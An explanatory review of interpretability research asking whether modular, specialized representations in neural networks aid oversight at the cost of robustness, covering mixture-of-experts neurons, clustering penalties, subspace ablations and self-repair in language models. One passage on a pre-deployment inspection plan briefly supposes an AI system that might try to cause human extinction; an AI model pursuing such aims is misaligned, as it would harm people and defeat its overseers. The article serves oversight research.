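# Do specialized, modular internal representations make AI models easier to oversee but more brittle?

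## What specialization, modularity and brittleness mean

An artificial neural network is a program made of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron adds up weighted signals from the layer before it and passes a number on. Training adjusts the weights until the whole network gives good outputs, usually without anyone assigning functions to particular neurons. In some trained networks different parts do different things, while in others almost every part contributes to almost everything. Specialization is the degree to which a part of a network serves one function and not others.

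The claim is that specialization makes a model easier to oversee but more brittle. Overseeing a model means reading, predicting, monitoring and correcting its behaviour from outside. A brittle model fails more readily when inputs differ from those in its training data.

Modular AI models might be easier to oversee for the same reason that any machine with separate parts is easier to check. A mechanic can test a car's battery without thinking about the gearbox. Sun and Guyon (2023) argue in their survey, *Modularity in Deep Learning*, that if different knowledge sits in different modules, developers can troubleshoot or update one module and leave the others alone.

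The second half of the claim, that specialization makes models more brittle, rests on redundancy. When many parts share each job, the others can cover for one that goes wrong, but a lone specialist has no backup. Sun and Guyon offer some limited support for this idea. They describe ensembling, which averages the results of several networks to get a more robust prediction, and they treat dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, as an implicit form of it. But the members of an ensemble are separate modules that all do the same job, so this is an argument for spare copies, which a network could have alongside specialization if it had, say, two specialists for every job. Béna and Goodman (2021), in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, suggest the opposite of the brittleness claim, that modularity may be important for robustness.

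Testing the claim requires comparing two networks with the same training data, similar size and equal accuracy on ordinary inputs, one of which is more specialized by some stated measure. If specialization makes models easier to oversee, people should do a specified oversight task better, or with less effort, on the more specialized network. If it also makes models more brittle, that network should lose more accuracy under a specified disturbance. The networks need to be matched because a worse network will look brittle, and a smaller one will look easier to read, however they are organized internally. One half of the claim can also be true without the other. If specialization makes a network easier to read without making it less robust, there is no trade-off to manage.

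### Three codes for four animals

Suppose a layer has to represent which of four animals a picture shows. A feature is a property of the input that a network represents internally, such as "cat" in this example. The table gives each neuron's activity under three possible codes.

| Animal | Specialized code, four neurons | Distributed code, four neurons | Superposition, two neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
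| Cat | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Dog | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 1, −1, 1, −1 | −1, 0 |
| Horse | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 1, 1, −1, −1 | 0, 1 |
| Cow | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 1, −1, −1, 1 | 0, −1 |

In the specialized code, each neuron is monosemantic, meaning it represents only one concept. *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025) calls this by its older name, local coding, and contrasts it with distributed coding, in which a pattern across several neurons represents a concept.

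No neuron in the distributed code means anything by itself, but anyone who knows the patterns can still tell which animal it is. Multiplying each of the four activities by the matching entry in the dog pattern and adding the results gives 4 for a dog and 0 for each of the other animals. Geometrically, the four patterns are directions at right angles to each other, and the code is a rotated (and here enlarged) copy of the specialized one.

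Superposition means storing more features than a layer has dimensions, so that features overlap. With two neurons for four animals, cat and dog have to sit at opposite ends of the same neuron's range. A readout that ignores negative values identifies each correctly as long as they appear separately. If a picture contains both, they cancel to 0, 0, which is also the code for a picture with no animals. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gave the idea its first full treatment, and a later survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), calculates the failure rate for two such features in one dimension. If each appears independently with probability *p*, the readout fails with probability *p*², or one time in ten thousand when each feature appears one time in a hundred. The nonlinear step of ignoring negative values is essential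 because a plain weighted sum never recovers more than half of either feature's variance, however rare the features are.

Writers use "distributed" loosely, for both of the last two columns. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) classes superposition as a subtype of distributed representation, and Elhage and colleagues point out that a code can involve every neuron in every input without any superposition. Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations*, describes a further sense, called composition. In the example, eight neurons represent sixteen coloured shapes, with separate neurons for colours and shapes that combine to describe a red triangle. Four on-off neurons could also tell the sixteen apart, since they have sixteen possible patterns, but then there are no neurons for "red" and "triangle", and the layer generally cannot represent two objects at once. Olah regards composition as very favourable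 for interpretation because people can understand the components separately.

The animal example also shows that brittleness depends on the kind of damage. Spreading features across neurons protects against the loss of a neuron, but not against noise spread evenly over all of them. If any one neuron is deleted from the specialized code, one animal can no longer be represented. If one is deleted from the distributed code, all four animals can still be identified, because the right pattern scores 3 and the wrong ones score at most 1. But if the two codes are scaled to equal strength and independent Gaussian noise of the same size is added to every neuron, both codes confuse the animals equally often, because rotation does not change the distances between patterns.

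### Where the specialization sits, and what counts as a module

For single neurons, researchers often measure class selectivity, which compares a neuron's response to the class of input that activates it most with its response to the rest, on a scale from 0 to 1. A subspace, one level up, is a set of directions in a layer's activity that may involve all its neurons. The dog direction in the distributed code is a small example. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, argue that researchers have conflated two conclusions, that neurons are not specialized and that the computation is not modular. The computation can be modular even if the neurons are not specialized, because the modules can be "rotated off the coordinate axes".

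Larger units can specialize too. A text-recognition system may use one network to identify the script and another to read it. Specialization at one level is weak evidence of specialization at the next. For example, a sub-network that handles only French text could consist of neurons that each respond to a dozen unrelated things.

Modularity, for its part, has a structural and a functional meaning. Structural modularity is a matter of wiring, with dense connections within groups of units and few between groups. A common score for it is

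*Q* = (1/*M*) Σ (*A*ᵢⱼ − *P*ᵢⱼ) δᵢⱼ

where *M* is the number of connections, *A*ᵢⱼ is 1 if unit *i* connects to unit *j* and 0 otherwise, *P*ᵢⱼ is the probability of that connection if one shuffled the wiring but kept each unit's number of connections, and δᵢⱼ is 1 when both units belong to the same group. The sum runs over all pairs. With two equal groups, *Q* goes from 0, when everything connects to everything, to ½, when the groups do not connect at all.

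Functional modularity means that different functions depend on separable parts, so disabling one function can leave another intact. The standard test, borrowed from neuroscience, is a double dissociation, in which removing part A harms function 1 but not function 2, and removing part B does the reverse. In a neural network, researchers remove a part by ablation, which means switching it off to see which functions depend on it. Saha and colleagues stress that this is a causal test and that selectivity is only a proxy for it, because two functions can activate different neurons without depending on separable parts.

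*Clustering units in neural networks* (2022) calls the relationship between a network's wiring and its function unclear. A few connections can carry a lot of information. Participants in the 2022 AI Safety Camp, a part-time research programme, also noted in *Introduction – what is modularity, and why should we care?* that two connections with sizeable weights can cancel each other out, in which case *Q* counts information flow that does not exist.

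### Mixture-of-experts layers and sparse autoencoders

Elhage and colleagues saw two basic ways to deal with superposition. Developers can build a model without it, or they can take an ordinary model and work out its features afterwards. They can also combine the two approaches.

Their example for the first route is the mixture-of-experts model, which has layers containing many sub-networks, called experts, and a small router. For each piece of input, the router scores the experts, and the layer runs only the few with the highest scores and adds up their outputs, weighted by score. The model can therefore hold many more neurons for about the same amount of computation. Neurons for German can stay idle on French text. Elhage and colleagues reasoned that sharing a neuron among rare features is useful when every neuron takes the same computation whether or not it is active. This advantage shrinks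 when idle neurons take almost no computation, so they expected mixture-of-experts models to have less superposition, though they did not insist that these models are the right approach. The design also doesn't guarantee that the experts will divide the work sensibly. Sun and Guyon describe module collapse, in which the router selects a few experts more often early on, so those experts get more training and the rest go unused.

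A sparse autoencoder takes the second route and leaves the model unchanged. It is a separate, smaller program that researchers train on recordings of one layer's activity. It converts the activity into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero for any given input, and tries to rebuild the original activity from that list. Each position in the list corresponds to a direction in the layer, ideally to one feature. For the two-neuron animal code, a successful autoencoder's list would have four positions, one per animal. Because the specialized parts belong to a description of the model rather than to the model itself, this method raises the question of faithfulness, which is whether an explanation describes what the model actually computes.

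### Five kinds of brittleness

A network can fail under several sorts of disturbance, and specialization need not affect them all in the same direction.

- Corruption: noise, blur, bad weather and the like degrade an input by accident. Corruption robustness is average accuracy on such inputs.
- Adversarial change: someone alters an input on purpose to cause an error. Adversarial robustness is accuracy in the worst case, under the most damaging alteration within some limit.
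- New combinations of familiar parts, such as a new sentence in which every word is known.
- Misrouting: a router sends an input to experts that are not suited to it.
- Loss of internal parts: neurons, connections or experts fail, or somebody removes them.

A distribution shift is any difference between the inputs a model receives in use and those it was trained on. Corruption, adversarial change and new combinations all count, unless the training data already included them. Losing parts of the model does not, because the inputs stay the same. Misrouting is also an internal error. An unfamiliar input may trigger it, but it can happen on familiar inputs too.

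An experiment that deletes neurons therefore tests the claim only indirectly. It is evidence about unfamiliar inputs if networks that tolerate damage also tolerate such inputs, and the noise example gives some reason to doubt that they must. For misrouting, the claim is close to true by definition, since choosing the wrong expert does no harm when the experts are interchangeable. Modularity is usually expected to help with new combinations. Sun and Guyon present reusable modules as a possible way to handle them, because a system can put known parts together in a new order.

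### What an overseer needs to do

Oversight covers four tasks. Reading means identifying what a part of the model represents or does. Predicting means forecasting how the model will behave on untested inputs. Monitoring means detecting a particular state or behaviour while the model runs. Editing means changing one behaviour without disturbing the rest.

Success at one of these does not guarantee success at another. Suppose, in the coloured-shapes example, that each of the sixteen combinations has its own neuron. A probe, which is a simple classifier that researchers train on a layer's activity, can detect red things by adding up the four neurons for red shapes, so it works as a monitor. But Olah doubts that such a layer has a "red" feature, and someone trying to edit how the model treats redness would find only four neurons, each of which also represents a shape.

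Shi and colleagues grade claims about a feature on six levels. At the first level, some decoder can extract information about the feature from the layer. At the second, a stated type of decoder can recover the feature accurately. At the third, the feature's actual direction has been identified. At the fourth, a reconstruction can replace the layer's activity without changing what the model does. At the fifth, an intervention shifts behaviour through the claimed pathway. At the sixth, an account of the feature predicts the effects of changes that weren't used to fit it. The second level can be enough for monitoring, but editing requires the fifth, and prediction in unfamiliar conditions requires something like the sixth.

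### How modularity became a safety topic

AI safety researchers' interest in modular networks grew out of a plan to inspect models before release. Daniel Filan, then at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), proposed "mechanistic transparency" in a post that CHAI announced in *Daniel Filan Posts on Mechanistic Transparency for Machine Learning* (2018). He wanted tools that turn a trained network into something like pseudocode, which its developers could follow without running the system. Filan's later post, *An Analytic Perspective on AI Alignment*, proposes that developers check whether a system could cause human extinction and whether it might try to, and use the results to decide whether to deploy it. Ideally, training itself would push models towards transparency with little loss of performance.

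A commenter on that post thought the work useful but doubted the plan, mainly because of its cost. At best, if networks are "nice and modular", the effort of understanding them grows in proportion to their size. The commenter thought faster growth more likely, because modules that make sense to humans may be hard to find even where they exist. Oversight would then take a rising share of the budget. Even with proportional growth, an understood system might cost a hundred times as much as an opaque one. Filan basically accepted the point about scaling and gave it as the reason to research how to make networks modular and how to identify their modules.

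The AI Safety Camp *Introduction* also raises the hope that if an agent's goals sat in a module of their own, people might find and modify them, or even freeze them while the rest of the system went on learning, though it calls this last scheme highly doubtful. It also argues that modular designs cope better with unforeseen change, which contradicts the claim that they are more brittle. A change in one aspect of the environment should require new weights in only one module, and if that module holds a tenth of the weights, the search for a new solution has a tenth as many dimensions. This is a good argument about how fast a network can *relearn*. It applies much less to a network whose weights stay fixed when an unfamiliar input arrives, which is the situation the brittleness claim is mostly about.

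*Internal Interfaces Are a High-Priority Interpretability Target*, a post on the forum LessWrong, focuses on the channels between modules rather than the modules themselves. Two modules that cooperate have to exchange messages in a stable format, so anyone who worked out the format could read every message in it. Edits made in the channel should also have few side effects, because its only function is to carry messages.

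A premise of the argument is that trained networks have modules because all software does. One commenter, who had spent five years reading the source code of the database engine InnoDB, disagreed. A single InnoDB function has more than 1,500 lines, refers to hundreds of variables and takes part in almost every query. After twenty years of optimization, it probably works quite correctly with no clear internal boundaries. The commenter expected training to produce something similar because it also takes the easiest shortcuts. Another participant found the example unconvincing and suspected that the two of them meant different things by modularity.

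## Whether modules and experts are easier to read

Ordinary training may not give a network clear internal boundaries, but developers can impose them by building experts and a router into the model or by penalizing connections between groups of neurons during training. To test whether this makes a network easier to read, researchers have mostly used indirect measures instead of asking people to interpret similar networks with and without these boundaries. Some have a language model describe each part and then check the description against new examples. Others measure properties that should make a network easier to read, such as how few neurons represent a concept or how few connections a task needs.

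### Neurons inside experts

A neuron is polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated things. Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, compared neurons in six mixture-of-experts language models and six dense ones, which run all their neurons on every input. They chose 58 concepts, such as nouns, LaTeX superscripts and loops in computer code. For each concept they collected 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), half of them examples of it. In every dense layer and every expert, they picked the *k* neurons whose average activity differed most between examples and non-examples, then trained a probe to detect the concept from those neurons alone, with *k* ranging from 1 to 64. If the probe does as well with one neuron as with 64, a single neuron represents the concept.

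Each probe's F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1, combines the share of its detections that are right and the share of true cases it finds. Probes on experts often came close to their best score with a single neuron. Probes on dense models did much worse with one neuron, but the gap narrowed as the probes used more neurons. OLMoE, which uses about one billion of its seven billion parameters on each token, scored higher than the dense OLMo-7B. Models with more selective routing also tended to have cleaner neurons. Mixtral, which runs two of its eight experts at a time, scored lower than Qwen3-30B-A3B, which runs eight of 128, but higher than the dense models.

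The comparison probably makes the experts look somewhat better than they are. The researchers tested each expert only on tokens that the router had sent to it, so the router had already done some of the sorting, as they acknowledge. This can also inflate the F1 score directly. A probe that always answers "yes" scores 0.67 on a balanced sample, but 0.95 if nine in ten of the tokens that reach an expert are examples of the concept and nobody rebalances the sample. The researchers also searched more widely among the experts, reporting the best layer of each dense model but the best single expert anywhere in each mixture-of-experts model. OLMoE has 1,024 experts with about a million neurons in total, against about 350,000 neurons in OLMo-7B. An overseer who only wants a detector for some concept benefits from having more neurons to choose from, but a detector inside one expert misses every token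 that goes elsewhere.

There are theoretical reasons to expect some real difference. Elhage and colleagues predicted that mixture-of-experts models would have less superposition, which is the storing of more than one feature per dimension. *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson, 2025) tested this in toy models. Each model had to compress 100 independent features, most of them zero at any moment, into a few dimensions and then reconstruct them. The dense model had 20 dimensions, and the others divided the same 20 among four, ten or twenty experts. The dense model stored more than one feature per dimension, while the experts stored close to one, and features per dimension fell as the number of experts rose.

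A smaller example in the same work illustrates the mechanism. A dense model with six dimensions represented ten of 20 features, and any of the ten could interfere with any other. A model with three experts of two dimensions each represented eight, but features in different experts could not interfere with each other.

The models with experts had cleaner representations but rebuilt their inputs less accurately than the dense model at every level of sparsity, though the gap shrank as the number of experts grew. The measure also needs some care because it divides by the number of experts active at once, which was one, two and five in the three models. If the usage weights in the formula already add up to one, as renormalized router weights do, this division lowers the score regardless of what the experts contain. Chaudhari and colleagues also use "monosemantic" to mean that features overlap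 less, and don't require each feature to have its own neuron. By that definition, the distributed animal code is monosemantic even though none of its neurons means anything by itself. So the toy result supports the idea that routing reduces overlap, but it doesn't explain why single neurons in real experts should be readable.

### Labels for whole experts

If an expert's neurons are fairly clean and the router sends it only related inputs, a reader might be able to describe the whole expert in a sentence without examining each neuron. Herbst and colleagues automated such descriptions. They first looked for text on which an expert had a large effect, measured by multiplying the length of the expert's output vector by the weight the router gave it. The router's choice alone doesn't establish a large effect, because the chosen expert may output almost nothing. They then gave a language model,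 Gemini 3 Flash Preview, 20 snippets with high values and the tokens that the expert promoted most at those points, and it wrote a one-sentence label. To test the label, they had the same model use it to identify which of 20 further snippets belonged to the expert. Ten did, and ten came from other experts in the same layer.

Most experts scored above 0.8, and those in Qwen3-30B-A3B often scored above 0.9. Few other studies of modules really test automated understanding in this way. But answering "yes" to every snippet would again score 0.67. The positive snippets also all came from the expert's 40 strongest responses, so an accurate label for those can still be wrong about the rest of what the expert does. The researchers labelled experts in three mixture-of-experts models and no dense layers, so we can't tell from the scores how large the advantage over a dense model is.

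The labels mostly describe narrow tasks. One OLMoE expert closes brackets in LaTeX, another continues chemical suffixes such as "-amine", and a third completes the abbreviations of role-playing games. Herbst and colleagues conclude that experts are neither broad subject specialists nor simple token processors. As further evidence, they grouped the vocabulary into clusters and measured how far each expert's promoted tokens departed from the layer average. In late layers, the departure was much larger with 5,000 fine clusters than with ten broad ones. The individual examples are better evidence, because some of that difference arises automatically when merging categories hides differences between two distributions.

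The failures show how a label could mislead an overseer. One Qwen3 expert got the label "Syntactic elements and connectors within philosophical, legal, or logical propositions and laws" and an F1 of 0.30. The expert responded to explanations and causal reasoning on any topic, but the snippets happened to mention Socrates and Murphy's law. In three of the five failures the researchers analysed, the label picked out only correct cases but missed at least 70% of the cases in which the expert was active. An overseer who relied on such a label would often wrongly conclude that the expert was inactive.

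The researchers also used the labels to write new prompts, 20 for each of 30 OLMoE experts. In "We need to address the elephant in the room", for example, an expert should activate on "the" and promote "room". In most cases the expert was the largest contributor to the target word in its layer or among the top eight. But OLMoE runs eight experts per token, so a place in the top eight shows little more than that the router chose the expert. It is more informative that the router consistently chose the expert on prompts written for it and left it out 80% of the time on prompts written for others, near the 87.5% expected from random choice. These tests don't measure how much worse the model performs without the expert. Herbst and colleagues recommend ablations and checks on unfamiliar inputs before relying on a label.

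### Training a network into clusters

Experts divide a model coarsely, and the designer fixes that division in advance. Training could produce a finer division by pushing an ordinary layer to split into groups. Filan, whose plan for inspecting models depended on finding modules, tried this with colleagues in *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021). They made simple networks easier to divide into clusters with little loss of accuracy.

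Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability*, use a more direct measure, the share of a layer's squared weights that lies inside clusters:

*C* = Σ *W*ᵢⱼ² δᵢⱼ / Σ *W*ᵢⱼ²

Here *W*ᵢⱼ is the weight from neuron *i* to neuron *j* in the next layer, and δᵢⱼ, as in the formula for *Q*, is 1 if the two neurons are in the same cluster and 0 otherwise. Suppose a layer has two connections of weight 3 inside clusters and two of weight 1 between them. Then *C* is 18/20, or 0.9, and halving the two weights between clusters raises it to 0.97. An ordinary image classifier scored only about 0.6 for two clusters, even after an algorithm had searched for a good split, compared with 0.5 for a random split.

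The training procedure goes as follows.

1. Divide the neurons on both sides of the layer into equal clusters, four in most experiments. The split can be arbitrary, because starting from a better one brought no lasting gain.
2. At each training step, compute the usual error on the task, and compute *C* for each layer that should become modular.
3. Subtract λ*C* from the error, where λ sets the strength of the incentive, and adjust the weights to lower the result. The network now gains from shrinking connections between clusters, unless the task needs them.
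4. After training, run the network with only one cluster on to see what that cluster can do alone. Then switch off only that cluster to see what the others can't do without it.

The last step matters because *C* concerns only the wiring. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, one cluster was necessary and sufficient for recognizing trucks.

To measure how much clustering helps a reader, Golechha and colleagues pruned away every connection that a class didn't need, leaving only the circuit of units and connections that carries out the task for that class. These circuits had 61.25% more parameters on average in the ordinary network than in the clustered one. The researchers call circuit size a proxy for interpretability, but it rather favours the clustered network here. The penalty has already pushed most weights between clusters towards zero, so a pruning program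 will find more to remove. A fairer comparison would be with a network that has equally few effective weights and no clusters.

They report no loss of overall performance, with accuracy above 95% on every class. A network with one small convolutional layer normally scores well below that on unseen photographs, so the figure probably refers to the training images. If so, it is weak evidence of how much clustering reduces accuracy on new inputs.

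The method's results on language are harder to interpret. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 small, an early language model, with and without the clustering term. In the ordinary model, no single cluster gave the right answer alone for about 30% of samples, compared with about 1% in the modular model. But for many samples in the modular model, three of the four clusters could each give the right answer alone, so the clusters seem to duplicate each other's work more than they divide it. It may also mean that the clustered layers contributed little to those predictions, since the rest of the model was still running.

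*Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle, 2025) reports clearer modules in reinforcement learning, where a network learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. It builds on *Seeing is Believing* (Liu, Gan and Tegmark, 2023), which gave each neuron a position in space, penalized long connections more than short ones, and swapped neurons during training to shorten the wiring. Soligo and colleagues applied this method to small networks that steer an agent through a grid, and the networks split into modules for different axes of movement. In one network, disabling a module by setting its weights to a large negative value cut up-and-down moves by 95%. Disabling a module in another network cut forward-and-backward moves by 83%.

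This lowered average reward by 0.8% in one environment and by 11.4% and 12.5% in the other two, measured at the point where modules appeared. The networks also lost about 90% or more of their parameters, so it's hard to say how much of any gain in readability came from modules and how much from the networks' smaller size. Results from the game Pong suggest that size matters a lot. There the method produced a single sparse module, with no division of labour, yet the drawing of the network made it obvious that the agent relied on its opponent's position. The researchers removed that input and retrained the agent with only a minor loss. This is the closest their work comes to a real oversight task, although others had already found the flaw. They leave user studies to future work.

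### Separated wiring without separated function

Both groups checked what their modules did by disabling them. Béna and Goodman show why wiring alone can't reveal what a module does. They built a network from two 100-neuron modules and gave each module an image of a different handwritten digit. The network had to output one digit if both were odd or both were even, and the other digit otherwise. Each module could do its part by recognizing its own digit and sending the other module one bit indicating whether that digit was odd or even.

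The researchers then varied *p*, the fraction of possible connections between the modules that were present. For two equal modules with dense wiring inside, the modularity score is *Q* = ½(1 − *p*)/(1 + *p*), with a maximum of 0.5. Their three measures of specialization were how well a retrained readout could recover each digit from each module, which module contained the weights most useful for recognizing a given digit, and how stable a module's activity was when only the other module's digit changed.

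On the readout and stability measures, specialization began to rise only when *Q* passed 0.49, which left fewer than 1% of the possible cross-connections. The weight measure rose earlier, but not substantially until *Q* was around 0.4. At *Q* = 0.35, which seems highly modular, the modules could have almost no specialization. Even 1% leaves 100 connections in each direction to carry a one-bit message, so the modules had plenty of room to share other information. If all weights were equally large, 1% would correspond to about 0.99 on Golechha and colleagues' clusterability scale. The threshold need not carry over to other architectures, but it suggests that a clusterability of 0.9 does not guarantee separate functions.

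In *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, Béna and Goodman (2025) used smaller modules to study what else produces specialization. When both modules saw both digits, they divided the work mainly if each was too small to recognize two digits by itself. They specialized less when the digits were correlated, because a module could infer much about one digit from the other. Specialization also changed while the network was running, and dropped as soon as well-connected modules began to communicate, so a label that fits a module at one step may be wrong at the next.

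### Experts with assigned roles

Another option is to assign each expert a role in advance. Kim, Babiker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Role Specialization Matter for Explanation Faithfulness in Mixture-of-Experts?*, tested this on models that combine several types of input, such as a screenshot of an app and a wireframe of its layout. Training pushes one expert per input type to rely on that type alone. Another expert handles information that the inputs share, and a final expert handles information that only their combination provides.

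The explanations in this study rank input features by their importance to a prediction. To test whether a ranking is faithful, the researchers replaced the top-ranked features with average values and measured how much further the prediction fell than when they replaced random features. A larger gap indicates a more faithful ranking. On the app screens, the gap was 16.45 for a model without roles and 13.21 for one with roles, so roles alone didn't help. The researchers then penalized similarity between the experts' internal representations. The gap was 17.53 with the penalty alone and 29.05 with both roles and the penalty, at about the same accuracy.

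The combined result varied a lot across its three training runs, with a standard deviation of 11.44, and the researchers chose the penalty's strength partly using the same kind of score on validation data. But the penalty also improved role-based models on medical records and film genres, and it raised the score of a standard mixture-of-experts model without roles from 20.24 to 28.97. Experts seem to need to represent different things before their assigned roles are useful. The study involved no human readers, and its explanations cover which inputs mattered rather than what each expert computes.

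### How readable ordinary neurons already are

The gain from a special design depends on how hard the ordinary network was to read. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that researchers had underrated ordinary neurons. They studied how Llama 3.1 8B, a dense model, chooses a verb that agrees with its subject, as in "The secretaries near the cars have". They scored each neuron's contribution, kept the highest-scoring ones, and fixed all others at their average activity. Keeping about 200 neurons preserved nearly all of the model's preference for the right verb form, and fixing only those 200 removed nearly all of it. Equally faithful circuits made of sparse-autoencoder features were no smaller.

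Earlier comparisons had favoured autoencoders partly because they measured a layer's output, after the layer had mixed its neurons' signals. Measuring the neurons before this mixing made circuits about 100 times smaller, and a better way of scoring contributions closed the remaining gap with autoencoders. The 38% reduction from clustering looks modest next to that hundredfold reduction, which required no retraining, though the 38% counts parameters in a small image classifier and the hundredfold figure counts neurons in a language model. Other designs intended to produce smaller circuits, such as language models with almost all weights at zero, also need to be compared with these smaller neuron circuits.

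This result is compatible with that of Herbst and colleagues, who found dense neurons much more polysemantic than those in experts, because a task can depend on only 200 neurons even if each of them also does unrelated work on other inputs. Such neurons are good enough for tracing one known behaviour, but a label given to one of them is less reliable across all inputs. Arora and colleagues expect mixture-of-experts routing to make models even sparser, which interpretability research could exploit.

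Their circuits are also still hard for people to interpret. When the model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, the method returned 257 neurons. The researchers picked 23 whose automatic descriptions were especially meaningful and sorted them into six groups, including one for Texas and one for saying a capital. Suppressing the Texas group made the model name the capitals of other states, and changing the activity of five of the six groups altered its top answer. The selected neurons therefore affected the answer in ways that fit their descriptions, but people had to choose them by hand, and the researchers say that reasonably complete circuits still contain too many neurons to interpret easily.

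## What happens when parts of a trained network are removed

Ablations, such as Arora and colleagues' suppression of the Texas neurons, provide evidence about both oversight and brittleness. If switching off a part stops one function and leaves the rest intact, an overseer knows where that function is and can edit it. The network's performance afterwards also shows how much damage it can tolerate.

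The result of removing a part is easy to interpret only when one function fails and the others survive. If every function fails, the part may have had many functions, or the network may have failed because it had never run without that part. If no function fails, the part may have been idle, or another part may have taken over its function.

Removing a part can even improve performance on a task. *Can Capability Enhancement be Localized?* (2026) proves this for a simplified model with several attention heads, the parts of a language model that carry information between positions in a text. One feature in the model interferes with task A but helps task B. With probability 4/9, training puts this feature in a head that carries neither task's own feature. Deleting that head then removes almost all the error on task A but roughly quadruples the error on task B.

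### Removing neurons and removing subspaces

Saha and colleagues test whether two functions can be separated at three levels. At the unit level, they sort a layer's neurons into one group for function A, one for function B and a remainder. At the orthogonal level, they rotate the layer's activity and then divide the rotated coordinates. At the linear level, they may also stretch and shear the activity, within a limit. The levels are nested, since reordering neurons is a special case of an orthogonal map, which is a special case of a linear map.

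A matrix *Q* turns the layer's activity *h* into *z* = *Qh*, which has three blocks, *z*_A, *z*_B and a remainder. The researchers train *Q* together with two simple readouts, so that *z*_A is enough to perform task A and *z*_B is enough for task B. Then they run the network on new trials. At every time step, they set one block of *z* to zero, convert the result back with the inverse of *Q* and let the network continue.

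They score the outcome with a double dissociation index:

DDI = max(0, min(*S*₁, *S*₂) − max(*C*₁, *C*₂))

*S*₁ and *S*₂ are the drops in accuracy on the task that each removal targets, and *C*₁ and *C*₂ are the drops on the task that each should spare. Suppose removing *z*_A lowers accuracy by 50 percentage points on task A and 5 on task B, while removing *z*_B lowers it by 60 on task B and 10 on task A. The index is 0.50 − 0.10 = 0.40. It is zero if the larger side effect equals the smaller intended effect.

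The main test used recurrent networks, which feed their own activity back in at each time step. Each had 256 neurons and learned eleven tasks from neuroscience with over 95% accuracy. The researchers tried to separate two tasks that share no computation: responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus and reporting the stronger of two stimuli. Some networks used the softplus activation function, whose output is never negative, and others used tanh, whose output stays between −1 and 1.

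| What the researchers removed | Softplus networks | Tanh networks |
|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Subspaces found by rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Subspaces found by a linear map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

In the softplus networks, 74% of neurons were specialized for one of the two tasks, and removing groups of neurons was enough to separate the tasks. In the tanh networks, only 30% were specialized, and removing neurons to disable one task did too much damage to the other. A more thorough search for the right grouping raised the index only to 0.08, but rotation made the separation visible. This supports Saha and colleagues' argument that functions can be separable without specialized neurons, so an overseer who surveys a network's neurons could wrongly conclude that its functions are inseparable. Even with the most flexible map, the tasks were harder to separate in the tanh networks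 than in the softplus ones.

Several controls count against the possibility that the map was flexible enough to create a separation the network doesn't have. For pairs of tasks that share a computation, the best linear map scored no more than about 0.05 in either kind of network. In another ten networks, which judged either the motion or the colour of a stimulus, only the linear level separated the two. Removing the motion subspace cut accuracy on motion by about 39% and on colour by less than 4%. Learned maps scored 0.261 on average in these networks, compared with 0.001 for random maps with equal stretching.

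In the motion and colour networks, a single direction in the activity predicted motion strength well (*R*² = 0.77), but removing it changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. The direction would therefore make a decent monitor but be little use for editing.

This is a reason for caution about the results on larger models, where Saha and colleagues measured what the subspaces contain but did not remove any of them. In Swin-Base, an image model, a picture's nearest neighbours in the style subspace shared its style 16 times as often as its nearest neighbours in the content subspace did. When they sorted neurons instead, the ratio was only 1.1. The information is clearly separable, but the model may not depend on those subspaces.

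The method also requires the overseer to name two functions in advance and collect examples of each. Some of the image-model maps stretched one direction about 10,000 times as much as another, so converting edited activity back could magnify small errors. Saha and colleagues leave open whether the three kinds of modularity differ in robustness.

### Components that cover for one another

In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos and colleagues (2018) tested the robustness of networks by ablating, or switching off, single directions in their activity (individual neurons or weighted combinations of several). Networks that had memorized wrongly labelled data depended more on single directions than networks that generalized well. A neuron's class selectivity was a poor predictor of how much the network depended on it. The link between dependence on a few directions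 and poor performance on new inputs is only a correlation. Experiments that raise or lower selectivity during training test its effects more directly.

Language models complicate such experiments because they can compensate for a missing part. In a transformer, the design behind most language models, each layer adds its output to a running total, and the final total determines the score of every possible next word. Researchers can therefore measure a layer's importance by calculating how much its output directly adds to the score of the model's answer, or by ablating the layer and measuring how far that score falls. The fall should be at least as large as the direct contribution, because later layers also lose any information they used from the ablated layer.

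In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found the opposite for most layers and prompts. They gave a seven-billion-parameter model factual statements to complete, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. In one example, when they ablated the attention heads of layer 18, those of layer 20 contributed more to the answer. Some later layers that normally lower the answer's score also lowered it less. The compensation was partial, but it is still surprising because the model was trained without dropout, so no parts had been missing during its training.

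*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) reports tests for the same effect in several families of models, removing single attention heads as the models ran on ordinary text. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the score of the correct word, and removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, the rest of the model has made up 0.3. For many heads in later layers, the rest of the model made up some of the loss. The amount varied greatly from word to word and sometimes exceeded the loss, so the correct word scored higher without the head.

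Perhaps 30% of the repair came from a rescaling step rather than from backup components. Before a transformer computes its scores, it divides the running total by a measure of the total's size. Removing a helpful head usually makes the total smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number and amplifies every other contribution. Rushing and Nanda isolated this effect in a small model, Pythia-160M, by removing heads from the last layer, where no later component could respond. Replacing a helpful head's output with zeros sometimes even raised the correct word's score. Replacing it with the head's average output, or with its output on unrelated text, can give a different result, so a head's measured importance depends partly on the substitute.

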